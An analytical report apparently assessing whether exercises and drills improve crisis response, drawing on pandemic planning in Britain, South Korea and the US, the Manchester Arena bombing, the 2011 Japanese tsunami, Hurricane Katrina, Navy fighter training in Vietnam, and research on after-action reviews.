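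Operation Yellowhammer shows that preparation for one crisis can help in another. Two former ministers told the inquiry that it had made Britain better able to respond to COVID-19. The government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy, built up stocks of critical medicines and learned more about its supply chains. Disaster researchers recommend similar general preparation. However, the operation had also delayed the pandemic work.

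### South Korea: reforms after MERS and a lucky exercise

South Korea had learned from its MERS outbreak, which the participants in Exercise Alice wanted to study. It built up spare hospital beds for isolating patients and a network of public and private laboratories that could quickly increase testing. The country's disease control agency (KCDC) also wrote a manual for new infectious diseases, trained staff with on-site exercises and completed a new emergency operations centre in January 2019, according to its slides, *The current COVID 19 situation and response measures in Republic of Korea* (2020).

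In 2018, the agency set up a laboratory task force for outbreaks of unknown diseases. The task force sorted such diseases into five groups by their symptoms and worked out the steps laboratories should take to rule out known causes. It then prepared a tabletop exercise based on a new coronavirus.

The exercise took place on 17 December 2019, before anyone in South Korea knew about the outbreak in Wuhan. *How South Korea had the edge after table top game came true*, a Reuters report in The National based on a government document, describes a scenario in which a South Korean family catches pneumonia on a trip to China and the disease spreads to their colleagues and to medical workers. About two dozen specialists worked on how to identify the virus, trace its origin and test for it. They used the same methods on 20 January 2020, when the first suspected patient appeared.

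Lee Sang-won, one of the experts who led the exercise, said it saved them a great deal of time but called the choice of scenario "blind luck" (Taipei Times, 2020). His team had good reasons to worry about a coronavirus after MERS, so the choice wasn't entirely luck, but they could not have known they would need the results in less than five weeks.

On 27 January, officials called representatives of more than 20 medical companies to a meeting at Seoul's main railway station (Hwang 2020, *Ten decisive scenes in the COVID-19 epidemic of South Korea*). Hwang, a professor of public health, credits the December exercise with making testing and containment easier.

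Saving time early in an epidemic is very valuable. Suppose infections double every five days until a country has enough tests to find and isolate infected people. A two-week delay in getting those tests would then multiply infections by about seven. Even a short exercise can be worthwhile if it prevents such a delay.

The evidence that the exercise helped comes mainly from Lee, who had helped lead it and had reason to think well of it. Nobody can observe how quickly the same laboratories would have developed a test without it. The laboratories had also been preparing since MERS, and the specialists' methods would have been of little use without their equipment and trained staff. Taiwan, which had experienced SARS, also expanded testing and identified contacts quickly, which suggests that a recent outbreak may have mattered more than any one exercise.

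Hallett also notes that officials in East Asia had a different attitude. They believed the right infrastructure could stop a virus from spreading, so they built it. Of the cases here, South Korea is the best evidence that preparation improved the response, because it had a suitable plan, acted on the lessons of MERS and used the results. However, a painful outbreak had given its leaders a much stronger reason to prepare than an imaginary one usually does.

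### The United States: an exercise and an unused playbook

The United States had also rehearsed a respiratory pandemic that began in China. Between January and August 2019, the Department of Health and Human Services ran a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion with 12 states and many federal agencies. In the scenario, a new influenza virus infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000. Participants disagreed about which federal agency was in charge, states had trouble finding out how to request supplies, and the country couldn't make enough protective equipment for itself.

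Many of these problems appeared again in 2020, so the exercise was realistic in important ways even though the virus was different. But its draft report is dated October 2019, about three months before the first American case. That left the government time to settle who was in charge, but probably not to build new factories. Its failure to act is therefore less striking than Britain's, where officials had more than three years to act after Cygnus.

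The White House also had a 69-page playbook for disease outbreaks, which National Security Council staff had written in 2016 after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. It listed questions officials should ask and decisions they should make at each stage, such as whether health workers had enough protective equipment and what to do if they didn't. It named coronaviruses among the possible threats. The Trump administration didn't follow it in early 2020, and officials said newer plans had replaced it.

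A plan can become less useful after the people who wrote it leave, as happened with the playbook. Obama administration officials had talked through a pandemic scenario with their successors in January 2017, but many of those successors had also left by 2020. New staff could learn from the document what to ask, but they couldn't get from it the working relationships or the sense of urgency that the officials who wrote it had gained from responding to Ebola.

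The United States had the highest score in the index but only the 41st lowest ratio of excess deaths among 57 high-income countries. Ledesma and colleagues blame the poor American response on states following different strategies, early rules that slowed the use of diagnostic equipment, and mixed messages from officials.

Their account and the unused playbook suggest that poor leadership and coordination were the main problem in the United States, more than a wrong plan. But nobody knows how much the playbook would have helped. A president who followed it would have asked about protective equipment sooner, but could still have faced a shortage and states that disagreed with his advice.

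### Exercise Pegasus and the later inquiry reports

Britain has since tried to correct several weaknesses of its earlier exercises with Exercise Pegasus. Healthcare Management's *Largest ever national pandemic response exercise planned* (2025) announced that it would involve every government department and thousands of participants from all four nations of the UK. A government answer on Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records, lists three main days in September and October 2025, covering the emergence of a disease, attempts to contain it and efforts to limit its effects.

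Pegasus therefore began much earlier in an outbreak than Cygnus and let participants practise containment. The imaginary disease was caused by a new enterovirus from a fictional island, according to a statement published by the UK Parliament. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. The planners avoided rehearsing COVID-19 again by choosing an enterovirus. The government says it will apply the lessons to other diseases.

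Early findings from Pegasus went into the UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which replaced the 2011 influenza strategy in 2026. This is a better start than Alice had, because the findings affected policy within months. But the full report isn't due until winter 2026. In January 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that the last phase of Pegasus, on recovery, would take place that summer (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

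Hallett had recommended a national exercise at least every three years, with a public report within three months of the end and an action plan within six. The plan would name who was responsible for each action, which would prevent actions from going unassigned as they did after Exercise Alice. If the government counts the three months from the end of the recovery phase, its report will be only somewhat late. But outsiders will have waited more than a year for a full account of the emergence and containment phases.

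The inquiry's second report, published on 20 November 2025, examined how leaders made decisions during the pandemic and concluded that the UK's four governments had repeatedly done too little, too late. This strengthens the case that leadership was part of Britain's problem, although better preparation would also have given ministers more options when they did act. The report made 19 recommendations, and the UK government has responded to each of them.

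In October 2026, the inquiry criticised pandemic planning in local government, and Healthcare Management reported that poor local planning had contributed to the pandemic's devastation. Central government shares the responsibility. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, got the report on Exercise Cygnus only after another organisation went to court in 2020, and it didn't learn about Exercise Alice until 2022. Its chief executive told the inquiry that councils would have planned differently if they had known that quarantine might be needed.

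## Do drills and exercises save lives in disasters?

Drills have probably saved lives in some disasters, but in at least one, earlier drills led people to a building where many of them drowned. Very few of the dozens of papers about exercises tracked how participants fared in a real emergency. Most of the evidence about lives saved therefore comes from individual disasters, where the effect of practice is hard to separate from other factors.

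### Why the effect is hard to measure

Serious disasters are rare, and each one produces too few patients for a good study. Suppose a drill cut the death rate among badly injured patients from 20 to 15 percent, which would be a large benefit. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 900 patients treated by staff who had done the drill and another 900 treated by staff who hadn't. The bombing of Manchester Arena in 2017, one of Britain's worst terrorist attacks in recent decades, left 116 people needing hospital treatment. Patients in one disaster also share commanders and blocked roads, so researchers would need patients from many disasters.

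The National Academies' *School Active Shooter Drills* (2025) describes the same difficulty in American schools. Shootings are rare, and so many uncontrolled factors affect who dies that researchers struggle to study the effect of drills with any precision.

Comparisons between hospitals can also mislead. A hospital that holds a big exercise every year may have more money or keener managers than one that doesn't, or it may have been through a disaster recently. If it then copes well with a train crash, the reason may be that it has more surgeons, not that it held exercises. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random which staff to train, but they can compare the trained and untrained staff in a real disaster only if one happens.

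Evaluations of drills and exercises usually measure something easier than lives saved. Many use the training specialist Donald Kirkpatrick's four-level scale: how participants react to the training, what they learn, how they behave afterwards, and what results follow. A questionnaire on the day of a drill covers the first level and perhaps the second. The review *Training Nurses for Disasters* cites a Turkish study in which the share of nursing students who felt confident rose from 23 to 88 percent after a disaster course. Confidence is useful in an emergency if it is justified, but a questionnaire can't establish whether it is.

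### What the reviews found

*Training of Hospital Staff to Respond to a Mass Casualty Incident* (Hsu, Jenckes and Catlett, 2004), an early review for the US government, covered 21 studies, 16 of them about drills. It concluded that drills seemed to improve clinicians' knowledge of disaster procedures and could expose problems with command, communications and patient flow. But organisers seldom designed drills to test how well staff cared for patients, and the studies were too weak and too varied for firm conclusions. Only one study evaluated a tabletop exercise, although these were already common.

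*The effectiveness of disaster training for health care workers* (Williams, Nocera and Casteel, 2008) applied a stricter standard, accepting only studies that had a control group and an objective measure. Only 9 of 258 studies qualified. Lectures and computer courses may have improved knowledge of disasters among ambulance crews and other staff outside hospitals. The results for hospital staff were inconclusive, and overall the evidence was insufficient to determine whether training improved knowledge and skills, let alone survival.

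The most relevant review for large rehearsals is *Use of Simulation in Full-Scale Exercises for Response to Disasters* (Pek, Quah and colleagues, 2023), which covers studies of exercises in which several organisations moved real people and equipment. Of the 5,488 articles screened, 20 qualified, all of them observational.

| Level | What researchers checked | Studies, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Whether participants valued the exercise or felt more confident | 7 |
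| Learning | What people knew, or how well they and their organisations followed procedures in the exercise | 15 |
| Behaviour | What people did in a real emergency | 1 |
| Results | What happened to the patients | 1 |

The last two rows come from the same study, which described the response to a school shooting in Highlands Ranch, Colorado, that happened six months after a full-scale exercise. One incident can show that responders used what they had practised, but not whether the practice helped, because there was no unrehearsed response to the same shooting to compare it with.

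Pek and colleagues still call the exercises generally effective, based mainly on what participants learned and how they felt about it. They also found that 11 of the 20 papers didn't mention a debriefing, but couldn't tell whether the organisers had skipped it or the researchers hadn't reported it.

Mahdi, Jafri and colleagues (2023) are more enthusiastic in *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)*. After reviewing 29 papers, they wrote that there was "no doubt" that such exercises were an excellent tool for improving disaster response, but they also asked for more rigorous evaluation. Their confidence goes well beyond the evidence, since questionnaires were among the most common methods in the papers they reviewed.

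*Assessment of the effectiveness of hospital external disaster functional drills* (Bajow, Alesa and colleagues, 2024) is a typical study. At a hospital in Riyadh, 141 staff responded to an imaginary building collapse, with 23 volunteers playing the injured. The emergency team assessed two-thirds of the patients in under five minutes. That is useful for the hospital to know, but the study had no second hospital for comparison and no later disaster, so it can't show whether the drill saved lives.

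Some newer studies are better designed. *Effective Educational Programs for Disaster Preparedness and Management*, a 2026 review, includes a randomised trial with 60 Indian nurse educators. Those who took a course combining online theory with practical simulation knew more than the control group and still behaved differently three months later. Disaster training can evidently teach people something that lasts for months, but the trial doesn't show that it keeps patients alive. An earlier review led by Skryabina found very little published evidence on how exercises affect real emergencies or long-term preparedness.

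Drills may still work, since researchers could easily have missed a substantial benefit with so few patients and so few follow-ups. But an organisation that cites "the research" as proof that its exercises will save lives is claiming more than anyone has shown.

### Manchester: the hospitals

On 22 May 2017, a suicide bomber killed 22 people in the foyer of Manchester Arena as 14,000 people were leaving a concert. The region's health services had held two large exercises eight weeks earlier, so researchers could study the exercises' effect.

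Exercise Elsa, a tabletop exercise on 22 March, brought together 108 people, mostly commanders and managers, to discuss two simultaneous incidents with about 400 casualties. Exercise Socrates, a week later, was an operational exercise based on a bombing and shooting at Manchester airport with 187 casualties. Ambulance staff distributed the imaginary patients among hospitals, which had to triage them in real time.

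Both exercises tested a new plan that fixed in advance how many casualties of each kind every hospital would take. Without such a plan, ambulance controllers have to phone hospitals to ask which have room, and the nearest one can fill up with patients who would be better off elsewhere. The plan was unfinished when the bomb went off, but officials decided to use it that night. One of the people involved said they would not have done so without the confidence they gained from the Socrates exercise.

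In *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response*, Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020) surveyed health staff between August and December 2017. Of the 86 who replied, 79 had responded to the Manchester bombing and the rest to two attacks in London. Thirty-six of the 86 had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 had not. The two groups had similar jobs and experience. The researchers also interviewed 21 of the Manchester responders, 13 of whom had attended at least one of the exercises.

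The survey compared the groups on 18 measures, such as how well people thought they had performed, how clear their roles were and how well their organisation had communicated. The groups differed clearly on only one. Staff who had been in an exercise felt better prepared by their training, with an average rating of 3.61 against 3.06. The p-value was 0.001, so this is unlikely to be a fluke, even with 18 comparisons. But they didn't rate their own performance significantly higher, and 92 percent of them had been clear about their main role, compared with 90 percent of the others. (Skryabina and colleagues say they used a four-point scale but report averages above four for some questions, so the ratings are hard to interpret.)

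A real benefit might not have appeared in those ratings, for two reasons. First, with groups of 36 and 50, a study has at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is about 0.6 standard deviations or larger. Second, the groups worked side by side that night. One doctor recalled that colleagues who hadn't attended the exercises said they were glad to have someone there who knew what to do. If people who have practised help those who haven't, both groups perform better and the difference between them shrinks.

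The interviews contain more specific evidence. One participant said that after the Socrates exercise they knew to keep operating-theatre space free for head injuries, and chose patients for surgery differently. Staff had trouble supplying blood during the exercise and solved the problem before the attack. One hospital used a one-way route for patients and kept injured children with their parents. Another responder panicked for a couple of minutes, then found the card listing their tasks and set up the control room "like clockwork". The responder wasn't sure it would have gone so well six months after the training.

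The operational exercise, Socrates, seems to have helped more than the discussion, Elsa. Of the 20 people who attended only Socrates, 19 said it made a difference to how they responded, compared with two of the five who attended only Elsa. The numbers are very small, and Elsa was mainly for managers, who may have had less use for practice at treating casualties.

The study by Skryabina and colleagues is based on what volunteers said about themselves months later, which doesn't fit their description of the findings as "strong objective evidence" that the exercises improved the response. Three of the five researchers worked for the government department whose exercises they were evaluating, though none of the three had helped to deliver the exercises. The decision to use the new plan is the best evidence, because it was a definite action with a clear link to the exercise. The claim that the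 exercises saved lives is plausible, but it depends on the judgement of the staff who treated the patients.

### Manchester: the police and fire services

The emergency services outside the hospitals had rehearsed too. Greater Manchester Police had taken part in more than 100 relevant exercises in the two years before the bombing. One of them, Exercise Sherman in July 2016, simulated a terrorist attack in the City Room, where the bombing later took place, according to The Independent. The lawyer who presented the evidence at the public inquiry said that all the problems from the exercises recurred to some extent on the night.

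The clearest warning had come two months before Sherman, when Exercise Winchester Accord simulated a terrorist attack at the Trafford Centre, a large shopping centre. ITV News' *Greater Manchester Police didn't 'cover themselves in glory' during training exercises* (2021) reports that a police inspector refused to let ambulance and fire crews in, delaying them by 90 minutes. The crews had been expecting a call from police commanders. The inquiry's chair, John Saunders, later suggested that the exercise had been "quite a disaster" (Counter Terror Business' *Manchester terrorism training exercise 'quite a disaster'*).

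The first fire crews arrived more than two hours after the bombing, partly because of confusion about whether a gunman was on the loose. For the first 40 minutes, there was only one paramedic in the City Room. Without the fire service's equipment, people carried the injured out on railings and pieces of cardboard.

Much of the trouble came from the role of the force duty officer, a police inspector who runs the first stage of the response from the control room. In Winchester Accord, the person in this role had too much to do. The police inspectorate also found in 2016 that the officer had so many tasks that some would probably go undone, according to The Independent's *Police warned about attack response shortcomings six months before explosion*. An inspector warned an assistant chief constable in person. By 2017, the force knew about the problem but had not done enough to fix it. When the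 bomb exploded, the duty officer, Inspector Dale Sexton, "simply had too much to do", Saunders said, as quoted in Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’*.

Britain had a national scheme to prevent this kind of failure, the Joint Emergency Services Interoperability Principles (JESIP). Under JESIP, commanders from different services should meet in one place, share information and agree on one plan. Saunders said the scheme "almost completely failed" that night, according to Professional Security. The commanders did not meet in one place and had no effective way of talking to each other. Better co-ordination might have saved one victim and possibly a second, according to IFSEC Global.

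Some of the failure had little to do with practice. Only seven of the 319 ambulance vehicles available that night could set off immediately, and experts told the inquiry that the same would almost certainly happen anywhere else in the country (HSJ's *Inquiry into Manchester Arena bombing calls for review of capacity*). An exercise can reveal a shortage of ambulances, but fixing it requires money.

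Saunders's explanation is partly that, although the official threat level was very high, "no one really thought it could happen to them" (Police Professional's *Inquiry criticises failures of emergency services on night of Manchester bombing*). This would explain how a force could run so many exercises and change so little, since people who don't expect an attack have little reason to act urgently on a bad rehearsal. Greater Manchester Police have since accepted that they did not make good enough use of these exercises, and the chief fire officer, Dave Russel, called his service's response "wholly inadequate and totally ineffective".

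Differences in scrutiny and in the task may partly explain why the hospitals seem to have learned from their exercises and the police don't. Saunders could compel witnesses to testify and had years to examine what went wrong at the scene, whereas the evidence about the hospitals comes largely from staff who volunteered to discuss their training. The hospitals also had the easier task in one respect, because their staff, unlike the police at the scene, didn't think there might be a gunman where they were working.

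Even so, the hospitals and the police differed in how they followed up their exercises. Hospital staff found a problem with blood supplies and fixed it within eight weeks. The police had a year to relieve the duty officer and didn't. Hospitals and ambulance services elsewhere have also failed to fix faults after exercises. For *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises*, Farahmandnia, Sartipi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 Iranian health managers, who complained that leaders treated drills as a performance and that nobody planned how to correct the faults afterwards.

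### Three evacuations in the 2011 tsunami

The tsunami that struck north-eastern Japan on 11 March 2011 allows a closer comparison, because people with different training faced the same hazard in similar places at almost the same time. After feeling the earthquake, they had about half an hour to an hour to reach high ground.

The city of Kamaishi lost about 1,000 people, but all but five of its nearly 3,000 primary and junior high school pupils survived. For several years, the disaster researcher Toshitaka Katada had worked with the city's schools to teach children three rules: don't trust assumptions about how big a tsunami will be, do the best you can in the circumstances, and be the first to run, so that others follow.

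Two schools in the district of Unosumai had to apply those rules. Both stood outside the tsunami zone on the city's hazard map. Pupils from the junior high school ran for higher ground straight after the earthquake. Children at the neighbouring primary school, who had started to gather on an upper floor, came out and joined them. They all reached the care home up the road where their drills normally ended, and saw that part of the cliff behind it had collapsed. They went on to a higher site and then climbed further. The sea flooded the schools and the care home.

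Many Japanese people called this the "miracle of Kamaishi", a name that Katada and some survivors dislike because the children had trained for it. The training is a convincing explanation for why they left so quickly and kept going, but it doesn't explain the whole difference in survival between them and the rest of the city. The children were also young, together and accompanied by teachers, while many of the adults who died were elderly or had gone back for relatives.

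Okawa Elementary School, in the city of Ishinomaki, is about four kilometres from the sea and was also outside the expected flood zone. After the earthquake, teachers assembled the children in the playground, as they had practised, and kept them there for most of the next 50 minutes while they discussed where to go. A hill stood directly behind the school, but some of the adults worried about falling trees and landslides. They eventually set off for a slightly raised spot beside a bridge, and the tsunami caught them on the way. The dead and missing include 74 of the school's 108 pupils and 10 of the 11 staff who were there.

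The school's plan for a tsunami was to go somewhere like an empty plot or a park, but it didn't specify which one. The drill had prepared the teachers for the first five minutes. After that, they had to decide where to go while surrounded by frightened children and parents. In 2018, the Sendai High Court ruled that the school and the local authorities had been negligent before the disaster because they had not corrected the plan and chosen a safe destination. Japan's Supreme Court let the ruling stand in 2019.

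The third case is the most troubling, because people did what they had rehearsed. The Unosumai District Disaster Prevention Centre was a new two-storey building not far from the schools whose pupils escaped. The city had intended it as a place to stay after the danger had passed, not as a tsunami refuge. The official tsunami refuges were on higher ground, but they were harder for old people to reach, and residents had been using the centre as the meeting point for their evacuation drills, which made it easier to persuade people to take part. They held a drill there on 3 March. When the tsunami came eight days later, many of them went to the same building, and the water rose almost to the ceiling of the upper floor. More than 160 people are thought to have died there.

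People learn whatever a drill has them do, including the parts its organisers chose for convenience. The Unosumai drill was prompt and well attended, and it would have scored well on most of the measures in the reviews. Residents knew where to go and presumably felt confident about it, and the building's name probably added to their confidence.

The comparison is imperfect because the communities weren't randomly assigned to different drills and survivors' accounts differ on some details. But the link between practice and outcome is unusually direct. At Unosumai, people died at the drill's destination, and the drill can explain why they were there without any difference in wealth or leadership.

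### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

In July 2004, about 300 officials met in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, to plan for an imaginary hurricane called Pam. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) paid for the exercise. In the scenario, a slow storm with 120-mile-per-hour winds pushed water over the levees around New Orleans, flooded the city and killed more than 60,000 people. Thirteen months later, Hurricane Katrina flooded about 80 percent of New Orleans.

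Pam's planners correctly predicted that many residents would be unable to leave, that rescuers would have to collect people from rooftops by boat and helicopter, and that the city would stay under water for weeks. They were wrong about some details, such as how the water would get in. They imagined it flowing over floodwalls that held, but in Katrina much of it came through floodwalls that broke. Katrina killed well over 1,000 people, far fewer than in the Pam scenario. The lower toll isn't evidence that the exercise saved lives, because the planners had assumed that many more people would still be in the area when the storm hit.

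Pam was more a planning workshop than a rehearsal. Officials sat in groups, each with a subject such as search and rescue, medical care or shelter, and wrote parts of a plan for the scenario. FEMA put off some of the follow-up meetings because it lacked the money, and the plan was still a draft when Katrina hit. Transport was one of the biggest gaps. The officials knew that perhaps 100,000 people in New Orleans had no car, but they had not settled who would supply the buses and drivers to get them out.

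Some of the finished parts did help. Medical teams set up treatment centres on university campuses, including a very large one in Baton Rouge, much as the groups had planned. Rescuers used a method from the Pam discussions. They took people from flooded houses to the nearest dry ground and went straight back for more, so they could save more people with each boat and helicopter. A second group was supposed to collect the survivors and drive them to shelters.

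But that second stage relied on the transport plan. Rescuers left thousands of people on motorway bridges and other dry ground, where some waited for days in the heat with little food or water. Tens of thousands more waited at the Superdome stadium and the convention centre for buses that came late. A half-finished plan can therefore achieve less than half of what the full plan would, because the people carrying out the finished part assume that somebody is ready to take over from them.

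Louisiana's biggest success was getting more than a million people out by road before the storm, by opening both sides of its motorways to outbound traffic. Officials had revised this scheme after long traffic jams during Hurricane Ivan in September 2004, so the experience of Ivan probably helped more than the exercise did, just as the experience of MERS may have helped South Korea more than any exercise.

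### What the useful exercises had in common

How recently an exercise took place does not fully explain whether it helped. The Manchester health staff thought it important that theirs had taken place only weeks before the attack, and they may well be right. But the interval between exercise and disaster was shortest at Unosumai, where the drill reinforced a bad habit.

A realistic scenario wasn't enough either. Exercise Sherman's scenario was an attack in the room where the bomb later went off, and Pam's closely matched the flooding of New Orleans. Exercise Socrates was less accurate, since it involved gunmen at an airport, but it still helped because hospitals need to share out the injured wherever an attack takes place. This fits disaster researchers' advice to prepare for functions that many emergencies have in common.

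The exercises that helped taught people an action that suited the real event and didn't leave them waiting for a decision or resource that didn't exist. Staff in Manchester's hospitals knew how many patients to expect and had sorted out the blood supply. In Kamaishi, the children only had to go uphill on foot. But the police in Manchester had practised with a duty officer who couldn't cope, and the planners in Louisiana had a good way of reaching survivors but no buses. Some of these weaknesses could have been fixed for much less than the exercises cost, for example by putting a second officer in the control room or naming a hill in the school's plan.

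Kamaishi's teachers had also taught their pupils to look at the conditions and go beyond the drill, climbing higher if a place seemed unsafe. The drill ended at the care home, and the sea would have reached the pupils if they had stopped there. Residents at the disaster prevention centre had practised only getting to the centre, so they felt safe once they arrived.

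## What do military training, war games and war plans show?

Armed forces practise for crises more than almost anyone else, and their record provides better evidence than disaster drills do that practice can change the outcome. The strongest evidence is from the Vietnam War, when the US Navy retrained its fighter crews and the Air Force, fighting the same enemy, mostly didn't. War games and war plans have a more mixed record. They helped officers who used them to look for faults, and did harm when leaders had only one plan or wouldn't accept a game's result.

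### Two services over North Vietnam

American fighter crews did much worse over North Vietnam than their predecessors had in Korea. *Adapting to Disruption* (Angevine, 2020) reports that between 1965 and 1968 they shot down 118 MiGs, the Soviet-built fighters that North Vietnam flew, and lost 55 aircraft. That ratio was about two to one, compared with almost 14 to one for the Air Force in the last part of the Korean War. By the Vietnam War, the Navy and the Air Force had the same main fighter, the F-4 Phantom.

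The United States stopped bombing North Vietnam in October 1968 and resumed in 1972. During the pause, the Navy set up the Fighter Weapons School, known as TOPGUN, to give fighter crews advanced training. The Air Force also knew that its crews lacked training in air combat, but decided it had no aircraft or people to spare for a new programme.

| Period | Navy: MiGs shot down to own losses | Air Force: MiGs shot down to own losses |
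|---|---|---|
| 1965 to October 1968 | 34 to 14 (2.4 to 1) | About 84 to 41 (2 to 1) |
| Last months of combat before the halt | 9 to 6 (1.5 to 1) | 27 to 24 (1.1 to 1) |
| January 1972 to January 1973 | 24 to 2 (12 to 1) | 48 to 24 (2 to 1) |

The Navy's total for the first period comes from The Aviation Geek Club's *A Memorable Day*. The Air Force's total is Angevine's combined figure minus the Navy's, so it is approximate.

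The size of the change depends on the baseline, but the Navy improved much more than the Air Force either way. The Navy's ratio rose fivefold compared with the whole earlier period, or eightfold compared with that period's bad final year. The Air Force's ratio stayed about the same on the first comparison and nearly doubled on the second.

Two losses is a small number, and two more would have halved the Navy's ratio. But luck alone is an unlikely explanation. The fighting in 1972 and January 1973 brought down 98 aircraft, of which 26 were American. If the services had been equally good, the Navy would have had two or fewer of those losses less than 1 percent of the time. (This treats every result as independent, which isn't quite true of aircraft in the same fight.)

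### What the Navy changed

In 1968, the head of the Navy ordered Captain Frank Ault to find out why Navy fighters were shooting down so few MiGs. The Ault Report, published as Naval Air Systems Command's *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (1969), is mostly about missiles and maintenance. It divides the firing of a Sparrow, a radar-guided missile, into steps that all have to succeed. In combat, the radar and the missile's guidance, counted as one step, worked 34 percent of the time. The motor fired 75 percent of the time, the crew did its part correctly 68 percent of the time, and the fuse worked 74 percent of the time. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of 13 percent.

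In practice firings in the United States, crews had done their part correctly 96 percent of the time. If they had done as well in combat, the Sparrow's success rate would have risen only from 13 to 18 percent. Judging by Ault's figures, equipment seems to have been a bigger problem than crews, at least for this missile. A fighter weapons school was the eleventh of fifteen recommendations on aircrew training, and Ault wanted the Navy to evaluate the school after a trial period.

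The Navy moved quickly: according to Angevine, the first class graduated in April 1969, and more than 200 naval aviators had taken the course by mid-1972. Experienced combat pilots taught them to fight aircraft similar to MiGs in size and performance. The students also learned how to teach the lessons to their own squadrons, which spread the training to many more people than had taken the course.

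Before the war, the Air Force's six-month course included more than 100 ground-attack flights and only six for air combat. Crews practised against their own type of aircraft, under strict limits on manoeuvring. These limits were a reasonable safety measure. The Air Force lost 824 aircraft in 1951 and only 262 in 1965, after it began to put more emphasis on safety. Realistic practice can cause losses even if an organisation never has to fight.

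### Was it the training?

Better missiles could explain much of the Navy's success. By 1972, it had a new version of the heat-seeking Sidewinder that scored 23 kills in 50 firings, while the Air Force's latest version scored four in 31. If the Navy's Sidewinders had been only as successful as the Air Force's, those 50 firings would have brought down about six MiGs, and the Navy's kill ratio would have been less than four to one.

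But a missile's success rate also depends on the crew. In a test Ault reported, experienced fighter pilots took about half of their simulated shots from positions where the missile couldn't have hit. TOPGUN's instructors also told crews to avoid the unreliable Sparrow. The Navy used Sidewinders for 23 of its 24 kills, while the Air Force used Sparrows for 30 of its 48. And a better missile doesn't directly explain why the Air Force lost 24 aircraft and the Navy lost two.

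The services also differed in tactics and experience. Air Force fighters flew in groups of four in which the less experienced pilots mainly protected their leaders, while Navy fighters flew in pairs and made better use of both aircraft. The Air Force avoided sending anyone on a second tour until every pilot had done one. As a result, its average pilot's flying time in his type of aircraft fell from more than 500 hours in 1965 to 240 by June 1968. Navy crews usually went back several times. These differences help explain why the Air Force didn't improve, but not why the Navy did, because the Navy was already flying in pairs and sending experienced crews back when its results were poor.

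Earlier warning of an attack clearly helped too. From late July 1972, an Air Force centre in Thailand called Teaball combined radar with intercepted enemy radio messages and told pilots where the MiGs were. The Air Force's ratio then rose to almost four to one, and at least three of its six later losses occurred while the system was out of order. The Navy upgraded its shipboard warning system in early 1967, before its worst year, so the upgrade can't account for its later success. However, the Navy also trained its controllers better.

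The hardest difference to rule out is the kind of attack each service faced. Many of the Air Force's losses came from MiG-21s that approached unseen from behind. Practising dogfights doesn't help much against an opponent the pilot never notices.

Training was probably still the largest cause. Angevine calls it the key difference, and Air Force F-4 crews interviewed after the war ranked it first among the reasons for the Navy's higher ratio. But the Navy improved its missiles, controllers and training in the same few years, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the school.

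The Air Force eventually reached a similar conclusion. Research had shown that most combat losses occurred in a pilot's first ten missions. In 1975, officers who knew of this research pushed for exercises called Red Flag, which were meant to give pilots the experience of those missions before a war.

### Reviewing what happened

Much of the learning at a school like TOPGUN happens on the ground, when crews and instructors reconstruct the fight. Researchers have tested these debriefs, or after-action reviews, much more thoroughly than disaster drills. In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined results from 46 samples, totaling 2,136 participants or teams. Debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations on average, or 0.54 excluding three unusually large results.

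They describe this as an improvement of about 25 percent, which matches a rise of about 25 percentile points for an average performer. It doesn't mean that people did the task 25 percent better.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) found a larger average effect of 0.79 in 61 studies. It covered more kinds of outcome, including attitudes and knowledge as well as performance, which may be why the effect was larger. *After-Action Reviews* (QIC-WD, 2021), a summary for child welfare agencies, says the tasks included soldiers finding their way across country, trainee doctors resuscitating a simulated newborn and factory teams reviewing their daily production.

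Most of this evidence comes from settings very different from a corporate emergency. Of Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's 46 samples, 40 involved simulated tasks. The teams had about five members, and the average debrief took 18 minutes. The six samples from real settings still showed an effect of 0.56, which is encouraging, but discussing one patient is much simpler than establishing what four departments did over a weekend. A 2019 paper, *Getting the most from after action reviews to improve global health security*, found no systematic research on whether these reviews improve preparedness for public health emergencies.

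Both analyses conclude that a review should match its purpose. If the aim is to improve a team, its members should attend together and discuss how they worked as a team. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli report an effect of 1.20 when researchers also measured the whole team's performance, but this falls to 0.55 without two of the unusually large results.

The two analyses agree less about how to run the discussion. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found that debriefs with a facilitator had three times the effect of those without, but only two samples had no facilitator. Keiser and Arthur, who covered more studies, found that teams did best when they led their own reviews. They also found that objective records such as video helped, whereas the earlier analysis had found almost no benefit from recordings and similar aids. A record seems especially useful after a confusing event, because people can't easily correct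 a false memory that they all share.

### What the Navy's war games foresaw

Between the world wars, the US Naval War College played more than 100 war games against Japan. Officers moved model ships across a floor marked out as an ocean, and umpires worked out the damage. In the early games, players often sent the fleet straight across the Pacific to rescue the Philippines. It tended to arrive weakened and far from any base where it could repair its ships. These results helped persuade planners to advance more slowly and capture islands as bases along the way, which is broadly what the Navy did in the Second World War.

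The Navy also tested ideas with real ships and crews in 21 large fleet exercises between 1923 and 1940. In 1929, the aircraft carrier *Saratoga* left the main fleet and launched a successful mock raid on the Panama Canal. The raid helped officers see what a carrier could do on its own, when many of them thought of carriers mainly as scouts for the battleships.

Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet during the war, later claimed that the games had anticipated everything at some level except kamikaze attacks, in which Japanese pilots deliberately crashed into ships. Historian Craig Symonds recounts the claim in Naval History and Heritage Command's *Nimitz Diary Unveils Naval War College Legacy of Learning*. Nimitz had studied at the college himself and made the claim after the US had won.

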